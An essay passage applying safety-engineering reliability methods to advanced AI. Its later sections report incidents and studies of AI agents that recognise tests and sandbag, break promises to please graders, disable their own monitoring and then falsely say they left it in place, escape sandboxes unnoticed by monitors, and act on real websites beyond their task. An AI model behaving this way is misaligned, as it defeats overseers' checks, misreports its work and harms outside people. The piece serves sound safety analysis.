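An earlier Utah pilot shows how testing AI can differ from testing a drug. In the pilot, a company called Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions for 191 common drugs. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. When the AI declined to renew, physicians thought it was too cautious in 31% of cases. One of Doctronic's chief executives said that the company could "tune the system"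 to approve more. A drug company that changed its molecule mid-trial would have to start again, and the 91% figure, which was measured on the more cautious version of the AI, may not hold after such a change.

About three months into the pilot, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. But outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses. Ordinary patients may never come across these, so the lack of reported incidents is weak evidence about what a determined fraudster could do. Drug trials don't need to test for this kind of manipulation, because a user can't persuade a drug to behave differently.

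### The rule of three

Suppose Nolla's AI treats 500 patients and none has a serious adverse event. The system may be harmless, or the company may have been lucky. If each patient independently has probability *p* of a serious event, the chance that none of the 500 has one is (1 − *p*)<sup>500</sup>.

Statisticians ask how large *p*, the chance of failure in each trial, could be before a clean record became surprising, which usually means it would happen less than 5% of the time. For *n* trials, the limit is where (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so this limit is about 3/*n*.

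Under the rule of three, if *n* independent trials produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. For Nolla's 500 patients, the limit would be 0.6%.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures in a billion uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30 million |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
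| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower. But a popular chatbot can reach a billion uses within days, so a developer who reports a thousand clean tests has not ruled out three million failures in that time. That might not matter if the failures are harmless mistakes, such as misspelt names, but even the 3,000 failures in the third row would be far too many if they were instructions that help someone make a weapon.

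The same rule works with time in place of trials. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) applies it to space settlements. For a habitat to have a 99% chance of getting through a century without a catastrophe, the risk has to stay below about 1 in 10,000 a year. Showing this by experience alone would take around 30,000 years of safe operation, whereas a prototype that runs safely for ten years shows only that the risk is below about 30% a year.

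Designers cannot make up the difference by combining records from habitats that have different designs or share a weakness, because the rule assumes that the trials are alike and independent. AI testers likewise learn much less from a thousand rewordings of one dangerous request than from a thousand unrelated requests, because a model that refuses the first version will probably refuse most of the others. The trials also have to resemble real use, and someone has to notice each failure.

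### A billion hours without a catastrophe

The airliner standard allows each critical system at most one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Even at that rate, a single system would give a fleet of 1,000 aircraft about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft carries many critical systems. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) give the 10% figure in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, where they ask how anyone could show that software met the standard.

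They imagined an observer who knows only that a program has run for some number of hours without failing. On their assumptions, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours after *t*<sub>0</sub> clean ones is *t*<sub>0</sub>/(*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*). After 1,000 clean hours, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, but only about a 0.1% chance of lasting another million. For even odds of a billion more hours, the observer would first have to watch it run cleanly for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. The rule of three requires three billion clean hours for 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one per billion hours.

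In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli did a similar calculation at NASA for a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. They worked out how long testers would expect to wait for a single failure.

| Copies running at once | Expected wait for one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
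| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Testers could instead repair each fault they find and project the improvement forward. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six programs. In one of them, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If progress continued at the same rate, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but testers would need about 340,000 years just to find the 23rd fault.

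Littlewood and Strigini explain that testing and repair bring diminishing returns because faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and repairing the rarer ones that remain achieves less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to gain confidence that it hasn't is to run the program for a long time again. An AI developer who retrains a model to remove an unwanted behaviour faces the same problem, perhaps a worse one, because retraining can also alter unrelated behaviour.

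Butler and Finelli found that how much time a developer can save by testing faster depends on how often the program receives input. If a program receives one input an hour and a tester can check each input in a tenth of a second, testing time falls from over a million years to about 32. Flight-control software receives around ten inputs a second, so its testers can't save any time this way. AI developers have an advantage because they can run huge numbers of copies at once and put years of conversations through a model in a day.

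In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back at their earlier paper and accepted that cheap computers had made very extensive simulated testing possible. They thought the greater doubt was now whether testers could trust the simulation and the method for deciding which answers were right. If a program that marks a model's answers cannot recognise a certain kind of failure, it will report no failures of that kind, even after a trillion tests.

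They still held their main conclusion after 20 years, but denied ever setting a fixed limit on what anyone could show about software. The limit depends on the system and the evidence available about it. Meanwhile, some requirements had become harder to meet. The protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, could fail no more than once in ten million demands, while a newer reactor design required no more than one failure in a billion.

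Evidence other than testing helps less than one might expect. Suppose a company's way of developing software has met the required standard ten times out of ten. With no other information, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the next project an 11-in-12 chance of meeting it, or about an 8% chance of falling short. Mathematical proofs can contain mistakes, and they depend on assumptions about the physical machine. Combining several kinds of evidence supports a stronger claim, but Littlewood and Strigini thought it would still fall far short of establishing a one-in-a-billion failure rate.

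Their most practical advice was to avoid needing such reliability from software. British nuclear guidance of the time never credited safety-critical software with fewer than one failure in 10,000 demands, however good it looked, so a plant had to have other protections as well. A company could treat an AI system the same way by assuming that it will fail at a rate tests can measure and limiting the harm each failure can do. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, also hold that testing alone is insufficient when a system poses significant risks.

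### When the safety argument might be wrong

Some dangers cannot be studied through repeated trials. Before the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, started up in 2008, some people feared that it would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. Others worried about strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert everything it touched into more of itself. Physicists had to answer with arguments, mainly that cosmic rays have been causing similar and more violent collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars.

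Like the calculation for the unsinkable ship, an argument of this kind gives the right probability of disaster only if it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put this into a formula. If *X* is the disaster and *A* is the argument's being sound, the probability we want is:

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

The upright bar means "given that". Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, but a reader thinks there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the report is seriously flawed and, if it is, a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster. The first half of the formula then comes to about one in a billion and the second to one in a million, so the reader should put the risk at about a thousand times the report's figure. If the physicists refined their calculation to give one in a trillion, the reader's figure would hardly change.

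A 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They divide possible flaws into mistakes in the calculation, the model and the underlying theory. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, for example, understood the relevant physics but left one reaction out of their model. The explosion was 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

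Arguments about colliders have had flaws too. One study used in the safety case for the RHIC, an earlier American collider, put the risk from strange matter below two in a billion per year, based on an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had even a 1-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being wrong. It also overlooked that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would be here to observe its destruction. Two researchers noticed this gap only after the collider had been running for five years. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts that another team called an upper limit of 1 in 5,000 on the chance of catastrophe "a comfortable margin of error". After a critic pointed out problems with the analysis, the team changed the limit to 1 in 50,000 and stopped offering a view on how much risk was acceptable.

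In both cases, the corrected work gave a lower figure than the original. Ord and colleagues are less convincing on how likely disaster is if a safety argument is flawed. They calculated that if society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, and the safety argument had a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, then the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified so low a figure. But a flaw in a safety argument is not evidence of danger, and leaves us with whatever we had reason to believe without the argument. Physicists had only speculative reasons to think a collider could produce a deadly black hole, so a figure far below 0.15% seems defensible.

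AI is different because, if a developer's argument that a model is safe is wrong, the model may still be able to do serious harm, and in more ways. The same 1-in-1,000 chance of a flawed argument would then leave a larger risk. A developer who claims that the chance of catastrophe is one in a million has to show that the argument itself is very unlikely to be wrong, which is often harder than producing the estimate.

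More calculation of the same kind won't remove this doubt, but an independent argument can reduce it. Physicists who assessed the risk of black holes from the Large Hadron Collider gave three such arguments. They argued that any black hole the collider produced should evaporate at once. If it didn't, it should keep its electric charge, but then cosmic rays would already have produced black holes that got stuck inside the Earth, and the Earth has survived. If that was also wrong, dangerous black holes would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If the arguments share no assumptions, a mistake in one doesn't undermine the others. Ord and colleagues also recommend having a second team try to show that the danger is real.

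The collider had a serious accident in 2008, unrelated to black holes. Helium used to cool the magnets escaped in a way the safety analysis had not covered. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026) describes the analysts' idea of a credible accident as too restrictive. Engineers later enlarged the pressure-relief system and reconsidered how fast helium could escape.

### What a clean record in use adds

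Strigini returned to this problem in June 2025, in a talk to the International Federation for Information Processing's Working Group 10.4, on dependable computing. He said that expensive analyses which put the chance of an accident at the required level are often wrong, even when nobody has been dishonest. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) illustrates the consequence with airliners. Suppose 90% of newly certified models crash at most once in ten million flights, as their makers claim, but the other 10% crash once in a hundred. A passenger who knows only that a model is new faces a risk of up to about 1 in 1,000 per flight, almost all of it from the 10% chance that the model is one of the worse ones.

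Engineers can lower that figure before the first flight with a backup claim. They might be able to show that the aircraft will crash no more than once in 10,000 flights even if their main analysis is wrong. The passenger's risk then falls to about 1 in 100,000. Strigini noted that regulators like to see this sort of material, although it would be unnecessary if they were certain of the main claim.

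Safe operation under strict monitoring also helps, but how much it helps depends on how often the bad models crash. If they crash once in a hundred flights, 1,000 flights without an accident make it very unlikely that a model is one of them, and the passenger's risk drops from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 7 million. If they crash once in 10,000 flights, most of them would also complete 1,000 flights without an accident, so the risk stays close to 1 in 100,000. Early experience therefore reveals very dangerous systems much sooner than moderately dangerous ones.

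Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has one of the longest records of any AI system that can physically injure people. In 271 million driverless miles, its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, according to company figures reported in Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (2026). Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) gives the reduction as 82%. The two numbers imply about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,025 for human drivers.

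The company did this analysis itself, but an independent study reached a similar conclusion. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, as reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, cautions that crash data are much harder to sort through for autonomous vehicles than for human drivers. Still, the difference is large enough that a fair amount of error would not erase it. There are too few miles for a firm comparison of deaths. People die on American roads at a rate of a little over one per 100 million miles, so even 271 million miles would include only about three deaths at the human rate.

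Nobody needed to explain the cars' neural networks to obtain this evidence, so it was a real success for learning from use. But on 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from freeways, after three of them drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 and a separate incident involved highway patrol vehicles, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). The department called the repeated intrusions into work zones an imminent hazard to public safety. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other cities too, but kept driving on ordinary streets.

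An average can hide a problem of this kind. Suppose human drivers crash equally often on every mile, and a driverless fleet crashes five times as often as they do on the 1% of its miles that pass road works. If the fleet crashed 87% less often than human drivers on the other 99%, it would still have 82% fewer crashes overall. Injury statistics also leave out near misses, so a car that drives past workers in a closed lane without touching anyone adds to the fleet's total of safe miles.

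Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* notes that the November order was also the second time in 2026 that safety problems had stopped Waymo's freeway rides in California. The company had taken corrective steps after similar incidents in May, but the intrusions continued. Waymo could not tell from its record up to May whether those steps would work, because the cars had not yet driven with them. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety': California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* reports that under the new order, the cars must stay off California's freeways until Waymo has corrected the problem.

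The regulator could respond this way because the failures were visible and local, and it could take the cars off one type of road without closing the whole service. Strigini's passengers likewise benefit from earlier flights only because one crash doesn't destroy every other aircraft. If the first serious failure of an AI system could be irreversible on a large scale, a clean record would reassure people until that failure happened, and nobody could use the failure to make the next system safer.

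## Do the methods of safety engineering work for advanced AI?

A boiler's safety valve works the same way on the day of an inspection as on any other day, and the steam does not study the valve to find a way round it. Engineers seldom have to state such assumptions, because hardly any machine violates them. Their methods would protect people against AI systems whose goals nobody knows if five conditions held:

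1. Tests resemble real use.
2. Safety barriers fail independently of one another.
3. The system does not work against its safeguards.
4. People can set operating limits and keep the system within them.
5. There is a safe state to which people can return the system.

Most of the evidence on these conditions dates from 2025 and 2026 and concerns AI agents, which are models that use tools such as a web browser to carry out long tasks. Much of it comes from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Much of the rest comes from the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before release.

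### Tests that a model recognises

In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed some of its diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. AI models can learn to tell a test from real use without being programmed to. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, say that this has become more common and that models also exploit loopholes in tests. Tests before release could therefore miss dangerous abilities.

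*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that in 96% of runs in one AISI test, Claude Mythos 5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it might be undergoing an evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that an evaluator was reading its reasoning. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning after being told they were monitored.

Because the model suspected a test in 96% of runs, the results are hard to check, though they are not necessarily wrong, since a model that suspects a test may not behave any better in it. To find out whether suspicion matters, a tester would compare runs with and without it, but only about 40 in 1,000 runs would be without it. Even if all 40 went well, the failure rate in such runs could still be as high as 7.5%, the 95% confidence limit given by the rule of three.

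A model could also hide an ability by deliberately performing badly. AISI reported in December 2025 that models could sometimes do this when prompted, but that it had no evidence of them doing it unprompted, according to the law firm CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026).

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem. During reinforcement learning, a program called a grader scores the model's outputs. A model may learn to do what its developers want, or it may learn to do whatever it expects the grader to reward. Models of both kinds behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, so an ordinary test cannot distinguish them.

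The researchers, who work at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, therefore changed what a model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of the model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

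The table shows how often two versions of OpenAI's o3 model, from early and late in one training run, broke the promise. Each figure comes from about 300 runs.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

A model that followed the company's leaders would have broken the promise more often in the right-hand column. Both versions broke it less often there, and the drop was much larger for the late version. That version was already breaking the promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, and it became honest when it learned that honesty would score well.

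These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the percentages are weak evidence about the product that customers used. But safety training might not remove the tendency. A model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward gets full marks, so the training has nothing to correct. In some transcripts, models even recognised that a choice between a grader and a user was a test, and chose the user because they expected that to score better.

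A good result on an honesty test may therefore show only how a model behaves when it expects someone to score its honesty. Bad results are easier to interpret. If a model attacks a real website during a test, people can decide to restrict it without knowing whether it would have behaved worse in private.

### Barriers that share a weakness

Developers put several safety barriers around an agent. They may train it to refuse harmful requests, restrict which computers it can reach and have a monitor review its actions. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that the monitor is typically another leading AI agent. According to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), developers often build these monitors from their own internal models and now rely on them as the main check on agents inside the company.

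A monitor built from the same model as the agent might accept the same bad reason for an action, much as programs written by one model tend to share mistakes. A developer could check this by counting how often the agent and the monitor fail on the same case, as Knight and Leveson did with ordinary programs.

A human mistake can also defeat several barriers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems. All four happened during cybersecurity tests that one outside partner had built. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake left the test environment connected to the internet. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards of the released versions.

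The tests should have had two barriers. The network would keep Claude away from real targets, and Claude might stop if it noticed that a target was real. This was a common-cause failure, because the same configuration mistake removed the first barrier and weakened the second. It made the instructions false, and a model that believes it is in a simulation has less reason to stop.

Anthropic found three of the four cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but that search missed a set of tests that also had internet access. In a later search of about 481 million transcripts, a scan for signs such as web addresses flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The scan does not rely on a model's judgement, so the two stages are partly independent, although Claude was reviewing the work of other Claude models. The search found the same four cases and no others as serious. Finding all four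 again is encouraging, but a search that caught only half of such cases would still do so one time in sixteen.

*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of safety methods, recommends giving safety barriers partly independent observations, models and authority, so that one faulty component cannot defeat them all. For example, a developer might combine an AI monitor with a network filter that ignores what the agent writes, and give a different team control of the off switch. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares such layers to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which are each imperfect but protect people well together. Unlike a virus, however, an agent that gets past one barrier may learn something there that helps it past the next.

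### Agents that look for a way through

When engineers multiply the failure rates of several barriers, they assume that the danger meets the gaps in each barrier at random. This can understate the risk from a danger that searches for gaps. If a fence has gaps along 1% of its length, a sheep that bumps into it at random will find a gap about once in 100 tries, but a fox that walks along the fence will find one every time.

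Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* recounts an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Several OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, then reached the working systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

In October OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents had weakened parts of the monitoring system meant to detect their misbehaviour. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards, but took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. One then falsely told the user that it had left the monitor in place. OpenAI thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents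 Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not count the cases among its most severe.

The same month, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases in which Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website or worked around restrictions on data. Anthropic said the known cases had minimal impact. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and it sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, which marked the tip as spam. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its report to "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping.

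AISI saw an extreme example after it accidentally gave a model an impossible cybersecurity test. The model kept trying to cheat and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's test systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

None of these agents needed a hostile goal. An agent that is persistent enough can test its barriers when they obstruct its task, whatever the task is for. This claim is weaker than the claim that almost any goal leads a system to seek power, but it is based on what real systems did. The incidents can't be used to estimate how often agents behave this way, because most of the transcripts that Anthropic searched probably gave Claude no opportunity to do so. They are still enough to show that designers should plan for agents that test their barriers.

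### What monitors still catch

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. A monitor may also read an agent's chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called this kind of monitoring a promising opportunity that might not last.

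In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews and predicted that oversight could weaken. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

In one AISI experiment, researchers told models to try to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what a program can reach. The monitor saw the models' actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that in the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The figure was 32% for a newer model, which AISI identifies only by the code name DERWENT.

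The Mythos model was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, but it still refused to try in 64% of runs. AISI left those runs out of the 45%. The model escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The 16% figure is a better guide to how often this model would escape if told to, and the 45% figure is a better guide to how well the monitor works against a model that tries to escape.

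Models can also now solve harder problems with less written working. Without any, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for the previous best model. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. These tests measured what models can do on request, so they don't show how often models do it unprompted.

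In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found likely causes at OpenAI of written reasoning becoming harder to monitor. Models that are better at predicting text can do more reasoning without writing it down, and reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can give models more control over what they write. Developers pursue all of these for other reasons, so monitoring could get worse without anyone deciding to weaken it.

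Monitors still catch a good deal of misbehaviour. In AISI's experiment, they detected nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found no evidence that OpenAI's agents had successfully tampered with their reasoning. AISI considers monitoring most useful when misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. A developer can therefore make monitoring more effective by strengthening the sandbox, since an agent that has to do something complicated to escape is more likely to be detected.

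### Limits inside and outside the model

Developers set some operating limits by training a model to refuse certain requests, and these limits have become harder to bypass. Testers at the UK's AI Security Institute found a general way round the safeguards of one generation of models in minutes, but needed several hours for the next, about 40 times as long. They could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested, according to the British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

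Instructions do not reliably limit what agents do either. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test in which AISI gave agents internet access so that they would have the same tools as a human attacker. In a small number of runs, agents went beyond their task and acted against real people and systems.

A limit outside the model is easier to check. Before a model runs, an engineer can try to reach the internet from the test computer. If she gets through, the limit is missing, whatever the model's goals are. This check would probably have exposed the mistake behind Anthropic's four incidents. It would not have prevented OpenAI's July incident, in which the environment was isolated but had a flaw that the models found. To be confident in an outside limit, engineers therefore need to know how good a model is at finding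 such flaws.

Nolla's acne system can choose only from a short list of treatments, which is a limit of this kind. Waymo can likewise keep its cars off freeways by giving them routes that avoid freeways, but a rule against entering construction closures works only if the car recognises the closure.

Tight limits reduce a system's usefulness more when its work is broader. A system that deals only with acne loses nothing if it cannot send email, but an office assistant becomes much less useful.

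### Stopping in time

After its own incident, AISI paused its most dangerous cybersecurity tests. It tightened control of internet access, began to monitor tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. By 1 October 2026 it could resume most testing. The pause was a safe state because nobody depended on the tests. A hospital that relied on an agent to manage its beds could not safely pause it unless people or a simpler program were ready to take over.

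An off switch is also useless if nobody knows when to use it. Philadelphia's police learned of the false murder tip almost twelve weeks after Claude sent it. One of Anthropic's four cybersecurity incidents happened in January 2026, and the company did not identify it until August. If those agents had done serious damage, switching them off that late would not have reversed it.

Withholding a model is not always safe either. In the earlier choice between release and delay, a dangerous model scored 0 if its developer withheld it. But the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI incidents all happened during tests or internal work. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that risks now emerge earlier, during development. A withheld model scores 0 only if its developer has also secured it or switched it off. Delay still limits how many people are exposed, but the tests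 that make delay worthwhile carry some risk.

### Starting from the loss to prevent

Leveson's approach to hazards begins with the states that a system must never enter, so it does not require a theory of the system's goals. An analyst could apply it to the false police tip as follows:

1. Identify the loss to prevent: detectives or a grieving family act on an invented clue.
2. Identify the dangerous state: an agent under test can send forms to real organisations.
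3. Set a constraint: agents under test can reach only copies of websites.
4. Look for ways the constraint could fail, such as a copy that contains a live link, and make someone responsible for checking.

These steps would protect the police whether Claude filled in the form out of persistence, confusion or malice. In Leveson's full method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), analysts also consider whether harm could follow if any command in a system never came, came when it shouldn't, came at the wrong time or lasted for the wrong length of time. For example, an order to stop an agent might come after the agent has sent a form, or it might interrupt a software update and leave a hospital's computers unusable.

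The analyst still has to know what the agent can affect. Nolla's analysts can go through every treatment on their list, but nobody can list everything an agent might do if it can run any program on a connected computer. The analysis can instead focus on the computer's connections, which are fewer.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) examines how far established risk management applies to the most capable general-purpose systems. It keeps the basic sequence of established practice, in which an organisation plans, identifies risks, analyses them, decides which are acceptable and reduces the rest. It also cites researchers who have adapted methods from nuclear power and aviation.

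Safety engineering is difficult to apply to general-purpose AI even at the planning stage, when an organisation following safety standards has to define a product's intended use, operating conditions and boundaries. Most AI standards predate general-purpose models and address narrow systems, for which this is feasible. A general-purpose model's abilities depend on how people prompt it, which tools they connect and what other systems it interacts with. Organisations also have to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, but Ziosi and colleagues find the methods for this immature and say that most organisations do not systematically list possible misuses.

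They sort the open problems into three kinds: those where scientists have not agreed on an answer, those where AI companies' practices conflict with established risk management, and those where everyone agrees on what to do but organisations do not do it. Only the first kind calls for a better understanding of AI. For example, a company can check a network connection without a theory of its model's goals.

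### What a safety case has to show

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* notes that makers of aircraft, medical devices and defence software have to provide one. The developer has the burden of proof and must identify the hazards, work out how they could lead to harm and show that its protections keep the risk below a maximum set by the regulator. Safety cases can leave out important dangers and, like the collider analyses, can contain mistakes.

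A developer might argue that an agent will not cause a serious cyberattack because it lacks the skill, because barriers would stop it, or because it would not try. To show that the agent lacks the skill, the developer needs tests in which it did its best. To show that barriers would stop it, the developer needs evidence that they withstand a deliberate search for gaps. To show that it would not try, the developer must know its goals, or at least how it behaves when it does not expect to be scored, and the o3 experiment shows how hard it is to learn this from ordinary tests.

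OpenAI calls monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases, yet Wang and colleagues expect monitorability to decline as models improve. A safety case that was sound for one model may therefore fail for the next, so the developer has to repeat the measurements that support it.

monika_j and Hobbhahn propose that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and test specific claims, such as that monitors cover every internal use of a model and would detect an agent that tried to operate outside the company's control. Apollo Research has announced a pilot towards this with OpenAI. The claims concern the monitoring, so evaluators can investigate much of it without first finding out what the model wants.

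### Can safeguards make the eventual failure worse?

In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne describe a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. It would be wrong to give it to her, because the chalk would help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall, so she might die instead of breaking a few bones.

They think the same may be true of AI safety measures. Their argument has four premises:

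1. A serious AI failure will happen, meaning one directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful people expect AI to be at its first such failure, the worse they should expect the world to be.
3. If people add safety measures, they should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. People should not do something that they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people should not add the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues do not object to sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments do not become more dangerous over time.

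Suppose the number of deaths from a failure doubles each year, from 20,000 in the first year to 320,000 in the fifth. A safeguard that postpones the failure from the first year to the fifth then leads to 300,000 more deaths. Even if the safeguard sometimes prevents the failure altogether, it can still increase the expected number of deaths. To reduce that number, it must prevent the failure more than 15 times out of 16.

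Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply, including the optimists' view that safety will improve faster than the danger grows, so the failure never comes. They answer that safeguards depend on fallible people and equipment, and that near-perfect safety becomes harder to achieve because it takes ever more precision, which causing damage does not. Even if AI helped with safety as much as it increased the danger, the balance would fluctuate, and a brief lapse could be disastrous.

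Others would limit the damage from a failure instead of trying to prevent it, like putting a net under the climber. In the example, a safeguard that also cut deaths by a factor of 20 would bring the fifth-year total down to 16,000, fewer than a first-year failure would cause. Cappelen and colleagues accept ordinary measures of this kind, but think the measures face the same obstacles as prevention and may also postpone failure.

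The remaining replies concern more than the first failure itself. People might learn from it, or AI's benefits might outweigh it. Or later disasters might be unavoidable, in which case preventing an early one still saves lives. If a terrorist is going to destroy a village, a town and a city, someone who can save only the village should do so, even though the first successful attack will then be on the town, which is larger. Cappelen and colleagues answer that the later attacks may not be inevitable, and that the loss of the village might have led the town to protect itself.

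Their first premise is difficult to defend if nobody can predict what AI will do, and they acknowledge that a sceptic about such probabilities could reject the argument. But the argument identifies a real danger in some safeguards. Højmark and colleagues fear that training may teach a model to behave well only when it expects to be scored. Visible misbehaviour would then disappear, and a company might give the model more access because it looks safe.

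Other safeguards, such as a network block, a short list of permitted actions or a delay, limit what AI can do when it fails, so the third premise need not apply to them. Small failures also matter more than the argument implies. No incident in 2026 caused anywhere near 10,000 deaths, but AISI tightened its controls after its own incident, and Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts. Developers can learn from small failures, provided that their safeguards do not hide them.

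### What people need to know instead of goals

The table compares what engineers can do without knowing an AI system's goals with what they still have to find out about the system.

| Condition | Protection that works without knowing the goals | What people still need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Tests resemble real use | Restricting a model that behaves badly in a test | Whether good behaviour continues when the model expects no score |
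| Barriers fail independently | An ordinary network filter alongside an AI monitor | How often the agent and the monitor fail on the same case |
| The system does not work against its safeguards | Barriers designed to withstand a deliberate search for gaps | Which gaps the model is able to find |
| Operating limits hold | A short list of actions that separate software enforces | What the model can do with each permitted action |
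| A safe state exists | Switching off a system on which nobody depends | How quickly harm could occur and whether people would notice |

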